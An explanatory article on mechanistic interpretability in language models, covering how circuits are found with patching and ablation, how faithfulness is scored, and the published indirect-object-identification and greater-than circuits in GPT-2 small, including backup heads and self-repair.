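# Why simple tasks are used to study language model internals, and what circuits leave unexplained

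## Circuits and how researchers find them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal calculations produce its answers. Training creates these calculations by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the network predicts text well, so nobody can simply read them as they would a program written by hand. Researchers who study language models this way have mostly worked on a few simple tasks in small models, most often indirect object identification (IOI) and greater-than. In IOI, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In greater-than, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number above 32. The usual model is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has roughly 120 million weights.

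Most results of this work are circuits, the parts of a model that researchers believe produce its behaviour on one task. The term makes sense only alongside the experiments used to identify those parts, and these experiments depend on how a language model is built.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It then produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities, and only the differences between logits affect the result. A token whose logit is higher than another's by d is e^d times as probable. Researchers therefore often measure success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong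 one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the right and wrong names in GPT-2 small across 100,000 IOI sentences. At that difference, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

Between input and output, every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer takes its input from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back; the stream itself does no processing. Because layers only add to it, the stream at any point is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A part in layer 2 can therefore affect a part in layer 9 directly, without the layers in between passing anything on.

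Two kinds of component do the computing. One kind, the attention head, moves information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the ones before it, and it "attends to" the positions with large weights. It then takes information from those positions, transforms it, and adds, or "writes", the result to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head attends is separable from what it writes once it attends there, because the query and key matrices determine the former and the value and output matrices determine the latter. A head at the last word of the IOI sentence might, for example, attend to "Mary" and write a vector that raises the logit of "Mary". GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

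An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) follows the heads in each layer. It processes each position separately, so it cannot use information from other positions directly. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, the neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and compresses the result back to the stream's size. MLP blocks have proved harder to interpret than heads. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis, partly because they had had much less success understanding them.

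### The model as a graph

Since every component takes its input from the stream and adds to it, researchers can draw the whole model as a graph. The components are the nodes, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that its output can reach. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The model has only 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, but it has this many edges because each head has three separate inputs (query, key and value), and each input has an edge from every component in the layers below.

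A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, made up of the components and connections that researchers think produce the model's behaviour on a given task. Researchers first define the task with a set of prompts, a rule for the correct answer and a measure of success. They also choose what to use as nodes. The classic circuits use whole heads and MLP blocks. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses features, which are directions in a model's activations that each stand for one recognisable concept. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses single MLP neurons.

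A circuit alone shows only which components are connected. The mechanism is the computation they carry out, described so that a person can follow it. For IOI, Wang and colleagues propose the mechanism "find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, output the one that is left". According to Hanna and colleagues, most studies first locate the components by experiment and then interpret what each one does.

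### Patching, step by step

A head can attend to "Mary" without affecting the answer, so researchers test its effect by changing its output and seeing what happens to the answer. The basic experiment is called patching. The example below patches one head on the IOI task, using invented numbers.

1. Run the model on the original prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3.5.
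2. Run it on a counterfactual prompt, in which the information needed for the answer is missing: "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". No name occurs twice now, so nothing favours "Mary" over "John", and the logit difference is 0.1. Save the output of every component.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite the output of the chosen head with the value saved from the counterfactual run. Everything downstream of the head recomputes from the altered value.
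4. Read off the logit difference. A fall from 3.5 to 1.5 means that the head was carrying information that differs between the two prompts and that the answer relied on. If the figure stays at 3.5, the head was irrelevant, or something else made up for it.
5. Repeat for the other components, and average over many pairs of prompts.

The logit difference suits this purpose better than the logit of "Mary" alone. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that it cancels out the effect of components that raise the logits of both answers equally, such as a head that favours names in general.

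Patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between them identifies the components that track which politician is named. It misses any component that represents that the answer should be a country, since that is true of both prompts. The choice of counterfactual prompt therefore largely defines the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, illustrate this with IOI. If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, patching finds a circuit for choosing the right name over a random name, which is a slightly different task from producing the right name.

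The experiment above breaks a working run ("noising"). Researchers can also run the counterfactual prompt and insert one activation from the original to see whether the right answer comes back ("denoising"). Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, breaking one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, breaking either one does damage, but restoring only one has no effect. An experimenter who uses only one method can therefore miss real parts of a circuit. Any method that changes one place at a time will miss some interactions, as *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves for idealised pairs of connected sites.

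Ordinary patching also doesn't show how a head's effect reaches the output. When a head in layer 5 matters, its output may go straight to the logits, or it may feed a head in layer 9 that affects them. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to distinguish these cases. They choose a sender (one head) and a receiver (say, the query input of a later head), and run the model four times. The first two runs record all activations on the original and the counterfactual prompt. In the third, they use the original prompt but give the sender its counterfactual output and freeze every other head at its original value, so the change can reach the receiver only directly or through MLP blocks. They record the value the receiver would get as a result. In the fourth run, they insert only that value at the receiver, let everything after it recompute normally, and measure the logit difference. A drop means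 the route from sender to receiver matters. They traced the IOI circuit backwards by starting at the logits and repeatedly looking for the heads that feed those already found.

### What to put in place of a removed component

Patching components one at a time suggests which ones form a circuit. To test this, researchers ablate everything outside the proposed circuit at once and check whether the model can still do the task. Ablating a component means replacing its output with something that doesn't carry its information.

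Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the output's usual average level. Wang and colleagues also found the results noisy. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, which removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that the average kept the information that a name comes next but not which name. An average can be a value that the model never produces. Rai and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work in which a component's outputs lie on a circle, so their mean lies at the centre. Resample ablation avoids this problem by using the component's actual output on another prompt, as in patching.

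The correct circuit can depend on which ablation method is used. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this on a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, so its algorithm is known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only position information, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit finders that used resample ablation, but compared their results with the correct circuit for zero ablation, and all three appeared to fall short. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when their results were compared with the correct one for resample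 ablation.

GPT-2 small has no known program to check a circuit against, so Miller and colleagues say the choice of ablation depends on what the experimenter wants the circuit to explain. Zero ablation is appropriate if the IOI circuit should include whatever determines that the next word is a name, and mean ablation is appropriate if that is taken as given. It would still be wrong to treat the choice as a matter of taste that has been settled.

 

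A circuit's score depends on the ablation method. Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovers 87 per cent of the model's logit difference, using mean ablation of whole components. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, which fits the published circuit better, the median recovery was well over 100 per cent. Resampling gave lower figures than mean ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 paper, gives a different reason to prefer mean ablation: patching made good scores easy to reach but led to circuits that looked unsatisfying on inspection.

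### Estimating the effect of a patch

Patching every connection separately takes tens of thousands of runs even in GPT-2 small, so researchers often estimate the results with an attribution method. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference responds to a small change in a component's input:

estimated effect = (counterfactual value − original value) × gradient at the original prompt

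EAP computes this estimate for all connections with two forward passes and one backward pass through the model. The estimate can be wrong because it assumes that the logit difference changes linearly with a connection's value. Suppose that a connection carries the value 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, and that the logit difference rises one for one with this value up to 1 and is flat above that. Actual patching lowers the logit difference by 1, but EAP estimates an effect of zero because the gradient at 3 is zero.

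Hanna and colleagues' remedy, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts' input vectors. If the connection's value changes in proportion to the blend, five evenly spaced points give values of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated fall is 0.6. More points bring the estimate closer to 1, but Hanna and colleagues settled on five. Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with real patching, and plain EAP always did worse. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) had earlier tested plain attribution and found only a weak fit to real patching (R² = 0.27).

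### Scoring a circuit

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit, with everything outside it ablated, matches the full model. Marks and colleagues express it as a ratio, which Mueller and colleagues adopted for MIB, a benchmark that compares methods of finding circuits:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the chosen measure, usually the mean logit difference, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. If the full model scores 3.5 and the empty one scores 0.5, a circuit that scores 2.9 has a faithfulness of 2.4 / 3.0, or 0.8, and one that scores 4.1 has a faithfulness of 3.6 / 3.0, or 1.2.

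A value above 1 is possible because some components work against the correct answer, and a circuit that omits them can outperform the full model. Whether this is a problem depends on the researcher's aim. If the aim is to describe how the model works, 1.2 is as far off as 0.8. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores, one that rewards high performance and one that penalises any distance from 1. An average can also hide errors on individual prompts. A circuit that overshoots the model's performance on half the prompts and undershoots it on the other half may still average close to 1, and Miller and colleagues found a wide spread of this kind in the IOI circuit.

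Published figures are also not always comparable. Wang and colleagues got the 87 per cent for IOI by dividing the circuit's logit difference, about 3.10, by the model's 3.56, without subtracting an empty-circuit baseline from either.

Researchers can use the formula to check attribution methods by the circuits they find. Hanna and colleagues did this on IOI, with the logit difference as the measure. Circuits from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8.

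A circuit can be highly faithful and still omit components the model uses. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to perform the task. A researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness but miss the other. A circuit is complete if it has no such omissions. To test this, they remove the same components from the circuit and from the full model and check whether performance drops equally in both. In the imagined case, removing the first circuit leaves nothing of what the researcher found, while the full model still performs the task using the second. A thorough test would try every subset of components, but a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so in practice researchers test a sample.

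A test that needs less computation ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running. Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues score the result with the same formula, but the ideal is now 0. In practice, a circuit can meet one of the two requirements without meeting the other. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) covers 16 circuits of 20 neurons each in a model of simple stories. Of these, 14 reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but removing the circuit cut the probability of the right word fivefold or more in only 11.

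The full model is trivially faithful and complete, so researchers add a third requirement, minimality, meaning that every component in the circuit should make a difference. Wang and colleagues require that, for each component, there is some set of others whose removal makes that component matter. The others may have to be removed first because removing a component has no visible effect while a substitute still works. Meeting this requirement does not show that the circuit is the smallest possible, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically do not claim that it is. Many report a circuit's size alongside its faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues, for instance, looked for circuits with 1 to 2 per cent of the model's connections that recover at least 85 per cent of its performance.

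## What makes a task simple enough to trace

Patching and ablation work only on some kinds of task. A child can finish "10 + 50 =", but nobody can trace how GPT-2 small does it, because the model gets such sums wrong. In circuit research, a simple task is one on which these experiments can run and give a readable result. Such a task meets six conditions:

- The model performs it reliably.
- The answer is a single token.
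- The prompts come from templates.
- Each prompt has a matching counterfactual prompt.
- One number measures success.
- A short procedure that a person can write down solves it.

Wang and colleagues chose IOI because it is "linguistically meaningful" and can be solved by a procedure that people can follow. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) audit GPT-2 small's mistakes on IOI. They say the task has "the right shape" because its one-token answer is easy to score and its names, places, objects and sentence patterns vary in controlled ways. They also wanted a task that the model sometimes fails, so that they could compare failures with successes, whereas researchers looking for a circuit usually want as few failures as possible.

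### What each condition allows and excludes

Patching measures how much performance falls when a component is removed, so the model must first be able to do the task reliably. If the logit difference is already near zero, removing a component can't lower it much, whatever that component does. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) had this problem in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, using prompts that put objects in coloured boxes and ask what one box contains. Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, got 57 per cent of them right, and the full model scored almost the same as the fully ablated one. Faithfulness is calculated by dividing by the gap between those two scores, so two random resamples of the same test prompts could give values about 122 percentage points apart. The researchers dropped the comparison. Requiring reliability excludes tasks at the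 edge of a model's ability, and for GPT-2 small these include some simple questions. When Mueller and colleagues told it that a box is brown and asked for the box's colour, with four lettered options, it produced the right letter for 6 per cent of such questions.

The one-token condition matters because a model's logits cover only the next token. If that token is the whole answer, a single run contains all the computation that produced it, and the effect of a patch shows up in the logits at the last position. A longer answer takes one run per token, and each token becomes part of the input to the next run, so a patch that changes the first token also changes the input for all the later ones. The condition excludes essays, conversation, and any step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

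Templates let researchers average across prompts. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Because the repeated name sits at a known position in each template, they could study what a head does at that position over many prompts. The same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another, so their mean ablation averaged only over sentences with the same grammar. However, people write about giving things in far more than 15 ways, and a circuit found on the templates may not cover the rest.

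A counterfactual prompt has to line up with the original token for token, because patching replaces the vector at one position with the vector from the same position in the other prompt. If a name took up two tokens instead of one, everything after it would shift. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) change only the last two digits of the start year, to give "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". Nearly every ending is valid for this prompt, so a component patched from it pushes the model towards years that are too early for the original. Many ordinary requests have no such counterfactual. For a request for a poem, for example, it is hard to say which small change would remove the information the model needs and leave everything else alone.

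A single measure of success doesn't require a single right answer. After "1732 to the year 17", any ending from 33 to 99 will do. Hanna and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the valid endings and subtract those of the invalid ones:

probability difference = (total probability of years above the start year) − (total probability of the other years)

If the model puts a probability of 0.88 on valid endings and 0.06 on invalid ones, it scores the difference, 0.82. GPT-2 small averages 0.817. But a model that always answered "99" would get a perfect score without using the start year, so Hanna and colleagues also check that the probability jumps between the year just before the start year and the year just after it. Both measurements work because the possible answers form a short list of tokens. A summary can't be scored this way, because nobody can list all the acceptable wordings, and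 good summaries can begin with many different words.

The last condition, a short procedure, gives researchers something to look for. If solving IOI involves dropping the repeated name, some component should respond to the repetition, and researchers can design a test for it. Choosing between "is" and "was" also takes only one token, but the choice can depend on many small clues spread over a passage, so there is no short procedure to compare the model with. Even for IOI, the procedure is only a hypothesis about the model, which could reach the same answers in another way.

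### Simple tasks and toy tasks

GPT-2 small learned to do IOI as a by-product of predicting ordinary text. Other researchers use toy tasks, training a small network from scratch on only one task. A common example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, so that 9 + 5 makes 2. Toy networks are easier to understand in full. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that their account of greater-than is coarser than existing accounts of toy models of mathematical tasks.

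*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduces the indirect object identification (IOI) task to symbols. Each sequence has a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a final marker, at which the network must output the name that was not repeated. With six names, there are only 60 possible sequences. A one-layer network with no MLP blocks gave each of the two names a probability of about one half when it had one attention head, and was always right when it had two.

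Simple algebra describes the combined effect of the two heads. The first adds roughly the same amount, a, to the scores of both names in the prompt. The second adds b to the correct name's score and subtracts b from the other's. The correct name therefore gains a + b and the other gains a − b, which is close to zero when a and b are similar. This is an approximation, because the second head also raises both names' scores a little.

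Wang and colleagues needed 26 heads working in several stages to account for IOI in GPT-2 small. Adhikari suggests that circuits in pretrained models may be more complicated than their tasks require, because one network has to perform many tasks. That may be true, but the toy network also had an easier problem. Its names were always in the same positions, and every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so its perfect score was on sequences it had already seen. The result shows that the basic logic of IOI needs only a small circuit, but it doesn't show which circuit a model trained on ordinary text will use.

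### Fitting a task to the tokens

The greater-than task leaves out many years because of how GPT-2 divides text into tokens. Its tokeniser, the program that does the dividing, tends to keep frequent strings whole and split rarer ones. It splits "1732" into "17" and "32", so a prompt can end in "17" and leave the model to complete the year. But "1700" is a single token. The tokeniser never splits it into "17" and "00" in normal text, so training gives GPT-2 no reason to predict "00" after "17", even where 1700 would be a correct answer.

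Hanna and colleagues therefore excluded every single-token year, which ruled out multiples of 100 and the years of the twentieth century. They also excluded the first and last usable year of each century as start years, so that every prompt had at least one right and one wrong ending. That left 768 of the 900 years from 1000 to 1899. The years they had to leave out occur most often in text, so the standard greater-than results come entirely from less common years.

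How a model splits numbers into tokens can determine whether researchers can study its addition. Rai and colleagues ran their arithmetic experiments only on Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta. Its tokeniser has a single token for each number they used, so the answer to "10 + 50 =" is the one token "60". Qwen splits numbers into digits, so its first output token would be "6", which also begins 61 and 600. A logit difference measured at that token can't distinguish these answers. Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem when measuring accuracy by letting the model generate as many tokens as the right answer contains, but their comparison of circuit-finding methods still covers arithmetic only in Llama.

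Accuracy pointed the same way. On sums of two numbers, Rai and colleagues measured 97.2 per cent for Llama, 28.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.0 per cent for GPT-2 small. Qwen's accuracy depended heavily on the wording. When the sums were put as questions in words, it got 85.0 per cent right with one phrasing but less than 20 per cent with each of two others. The sources disagree about how GPT-2 splits numbers into tokens. Rai and colleagues say that it lacks single tokens for most two- and three-digit numbers, while Mueller and colleagues say that it writes numeric answers as single tokens. The greater-than task depends on GPT-2 having two-digit tokens, which supports Mueller and colleagues, at least for numbers of that size. The disagreement doesn't matter here, because a model that gets no sums right has no working addition circuit to find.

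### How often GPT-2 small gets IOI right

Published accuracy figures for the same model on indirect object identification (IOI) range from about 80 per cent to over 99 per cent. Part of this variation comes from different definitions of a correct answer, and most of the rest comes from different prompts.

| Source | What counts as right | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Correct name scores above the other name | 99.3% |
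| Mueller and colleagues | Correct name scores above the other name | 99% |
| Mueller and colleagues | Correct name scores above every other token | 92% |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | First word the model writes is the correct name | 79.7% |

The first two rows compare only the two names. In the last two, the correct name must be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gives the correct name a probability of only 49 per cent on average. At their mean logit difference, the wrong name gets between 1 and 2 per cent, so about half the probability goes to other words, such as "the" or "his". A model that continues "John gave a drink to" with "the" fails the stricter test even though it hasn't confused Mary with John. The two scores can differ widely. Mueller and colleagues scored Llama-3.1-8B at 100 per cent when they compared only the names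 and at 69 per cent against the full vocabulary, well below GPT-2 small.

The further drop from 92 to 79.7 per cent comes mainly from one group of prompts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used 300 prompts with eight different objects. Of these, 45 were about "the keys", and GPT-2 small failed on 42 of them. It was right on 92.5 per cent of the other 255, which is close to Mueller and colleagues' 92 per cent, although the prompts were not the same. On four more random sets of prompts, its overall accuracy was at most 85.7 per cent, and it failed on at least 75 per cent of the prompts about keys in every set. Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected a feature that responds to cryptographic keys, but removing it from the model did not help. The reason may simply be that "gave the keys to" is often followed by "the", which their rule counts as a failure.

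They say their 79.7 per cent is within the range Wang and colleagues reported, but the two figures measure different things. This matters because researchers find IOI circuits using the logit difference. Such a circuit explains why "Mary" scores higher than "John", but it need not explain why the model produces a name at all.

### The concept and the behaviour tested

An indirect object is a grammatical role, the person who receives something. The standard prompts test something closer to finding the name that is not repeated. That name is always the indirect object in those prompts, but Wang and colleagues separated the two by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives Mary the milk. A reader can still tell that Mary gets the milk, but GPT-2 small scored the wrong name higher in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John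 instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors.

Rai and colleagues tested a variant that ends with John being given a drink "by", where the expected answer is "Mary". Mary is the giver, not the indirect object, yet GPT-2 small was right 94.8 per cent of the time. But even "find the name that is not repeated" overstates what the model can do. When the first clause named three people and two of them were repeated, accuracy fell to 60.8 per cent, although the same rule still gives the right answer.

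Greater-than has the same problem. GPT-2 small does well on some prompts that aren't about how long an event lasted, such as price ranges. But Hanna and colleagues also gave it prompts in which an event "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", where YY stands for two digits. The answer should be a smaller number, but the model still favoured larger ones. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", where a larger number is correct, it repeated YY. It also tended to continue short lists of random four-digit numbers with a larger number than the last, though less so as the lists grew to 20 items. Much of this model's "greater-than" behaviour may be a tendency to continue upwards from a number, which happens to give correct answers when the sentence is about how long a war lasted.

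## The two standard tasks and their circuits

In both standard tasks, the model must give its answer at the last token of the prompt, using information from earlier tokens. For IOI, the answer is one of those tokens, "Mary", so copying it is enough. For greater-than, no valid ending appears in the prompt, so the model has to work out which numbers are greater than "32". The published circuits reflect this difference. The IOI circuit consists entirely of attention heads, while the greater-than circuit relies mainly on MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit in 2022, and Hanna and colleagues described the greater-than circuit in 2023. Both are early results, and other researchers have since tested the circuits more strictly.

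### Following Mary and John through the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit has 26 attention heads, which Wang and colleagues sort into seven classes. Heads are numbered by layer and then by head, both counting from 0, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the heads matter at the positions of "went", the second "John" and the final "to".

The early heads detect the repeated "John" by two routes. On the direct route, duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and write its position into the stream. The other route takes two steps. At "went", previous-token heads attend to the word just before and record that it was "John". Induction heads at the second "John" then attend to "went" because it carries this record. Induction heads normally help a model continue a repeated pattern by raising the score of "B" after "A B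 ... A", which here would mean predicting "went" after the second "John". In the IOI circuit, their output instead points to the first "John" and signals that the name has occurred before.

The S-inhibition heads (S for "subject", the person giving) bring this information to the end of the prompt. At "to", they attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and write information from that position into the stream. This information enters the queries of the name mover heads, which determine where those heads attend, so they attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, so the logit of "Mary" goes up.

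Two negative name movers attend to names in the same way but lower the score of the name they attend to, which makes the right answer less likely. The eight backup name movers do little of the copying unless a researcher removes the name movers.

| Class | Heads | Position | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
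| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies |

### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Wang and colleagues found these heads in reverse order, using path patching. The replacement values came from sentences with three unrelated names, as in their mean ablation. They first patched each head's direct route to the logits. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply reduced the logit difference, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 increased it.

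"Interpretability in the Wild" tested whether the three name mover heads copy names by simulating each head attending to a single name and nothing else. It took the residual stream at that name after the first MLP block, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, and converted the result into logits. For each name mover, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The two negative heads scored 98 per cent on the same test with the sign of their output reversed.

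Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary". They set aside the values, which seemed only to carry the name being copied, and the keys, because "Mary" comes so early that the stream there can hold little about the rest of the sentence. That left the queries at "to". By patching routes into these queries, they identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so Wang and colleagues named them "S-inhibition heads".

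They then traced what feeds the values of the S-inhibition heads at the second "John", and found two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. When they traced the S-inhibition heads' keys, they found three more heads with less tidy attention patterns, which they called "fuzzy" versions of the same two types. They also traced the induction heads' keys at "went" back to the two previous-token heads.

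Path patching shows that a route matters, but not what information travels along it. For the early heads, Wang and colleagues relied partly on a separate test in which a sequence of random tokens occurs twice in a row. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more strongly than any other heads in the model, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five strongest at the induction pattern. The fuzzy duplicate-token head, 0.10, didn't show up on this test. Wang and colleagues did not have time for some checks, such as whether the weights of the duplicate-token heads copy position information.

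### Avoiding John by name and by position

The S-inhibition heads could indicate which name to drop in two ways. They could pass on the repeated name itself, so that the name movers avoid "John" wherever it appears, or they could pass on its position. Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) paraphrases the position signal as an instruction not to attend to the name in the first (or second) position.

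Both signals lead to the same answer in an ordinary prompt, so Wang and colleagues constructed prompts to separate their effects. One prompt swaps the first two names: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". They inserted the S-inhibition heads' output from this prompt into a run on the original. The token signal still indicated "John", but the position signal now indicated the first name, which in the original is "Mary". The logit difference fell from 3.55 to -0.99, so the model now ranked "John" above "Mary". Other prompts used random names, which makes the token signal irrelevant, or made Mary the giver, which reverses the token signal.

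| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| "John" (original) | 3.55 | -0.99 |
| A random name | 2.45 | -1.96 |
| "Mary" (reversed) | 1.77 | -3.16 |

A simple sum fits these six results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

P is 1 for the original position signal and -1 for the reversed one. T is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for a random name and -1 for the reversed signal. Position has more than twice the weight of the name. For the swapped names, the formula gives -2.31 + 0.99, or -1.32, while the measured value was -0.99. The formula's average error is 7 per cent of the original logit difference. Mueller and colleagues adopted the same two signals for MIB's high-level model of IOI, which predicts the logit difference from them.

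The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with ones carrying an altered position, the logit difference fell by at least 88 per cent as much as when they altered the S-inhibition heads directly. Altering the name but not the position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. The name probably reaches the S-inhibition heads more directly, since they attend to the second "John".

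Wang and colleagues say they don't have a complete answer for what the position signal encodes, but they expect it to be mostly the distance between the two occurrences of "John". In support, they inserted S-inhibition outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two occurrences, and the logit difference hardly changed (3.56 before, 3.57 after).

### Backup name movers

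Several heads in each class do similar jobs, so Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers together to check for similar heads they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They repeated the path patching on the model without these heads and found that other heads had made up most of the loss. Some heads that had previously favoured "Mary" only slightly were now the main contributors. The negative heads also pushed against "Mary" less, and one of them, 10.7, switched to favouring it.

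The backup class is loosely defined. Wang and colleagues included the eight heads that weren't already in another class and had an effect of more than 2 per cent after the removal, a choice they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's score.

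Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal on their own prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11 per cent. Removing the backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. A backup head has little effect while the name movers work, so Gong and colleagues measured the effect of ablating each head with and without the name movers, and ranked heads by how much the effect grew when the name movers were gone. This ranking placed a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the 94 per cent figure fell to about 40 per cent, so the backup heads respond to the loss of the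 name movers in particular.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads arise from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found evidence in *The Hydra Effect* that dropout is not the full explanation. They removed whole attention layers from a model with 7 billion weights while it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often partly compensated, even though the model was trained without dropout.

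*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes 39 per cent of the compensation on IOI to the two negative heads. On ordinary text, head 10.7 mainly lowers the score of tokens that the model is about to repeat. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier layers predict "love" again, and 10.7 lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. On IOI prompts, the name movers predict "Mary", so the same head lowers the score of "Mary". Without the name movers, the head has less of a prediction to suppress, and the score of "Mary" recovers somewhat. This explains the negative heads better than Wang and colleagues' speculation that they hedge against confident mistakes, although reducing overconfidence may still be why they form.

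The backup heads respond in the opposite way, attending less to a name when the name movers are copying it and more when the copying stops. McDougall and colleagues couldn't fully explain what controls this.

Some compensation happens without a backup component. Before GPT-2 computes its logits, a step called layer norm rescales the stream to a standard size. If ablating a head shrinks the stream, layer norm enlarges everything that remains, including other contributions to the right answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) estimates that this accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of the compensation measured on general text. The paper reports compensation across several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. An ablation can therefore make a head look less important than it is, by an amount that is hard to predict.

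### The original tests of the IOI circuit

The circuit recovers 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference, a shortfall of 0.46, but this is weak evidence for the full set of heads. Wang and colleagues also tested a "naive" circuit of only 13 heads, without the backup, negative or fuzzy heads, and by their measure it came within 0.1 of the full model.

The two circuits differed more on completeness, which depends on the gap between a circuit and the model after both lose the same heads. For the 26-head circuit, the gap stayed small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads. The naive circuit did much worse on both tests because the model had backup heads that the circuit lacked.

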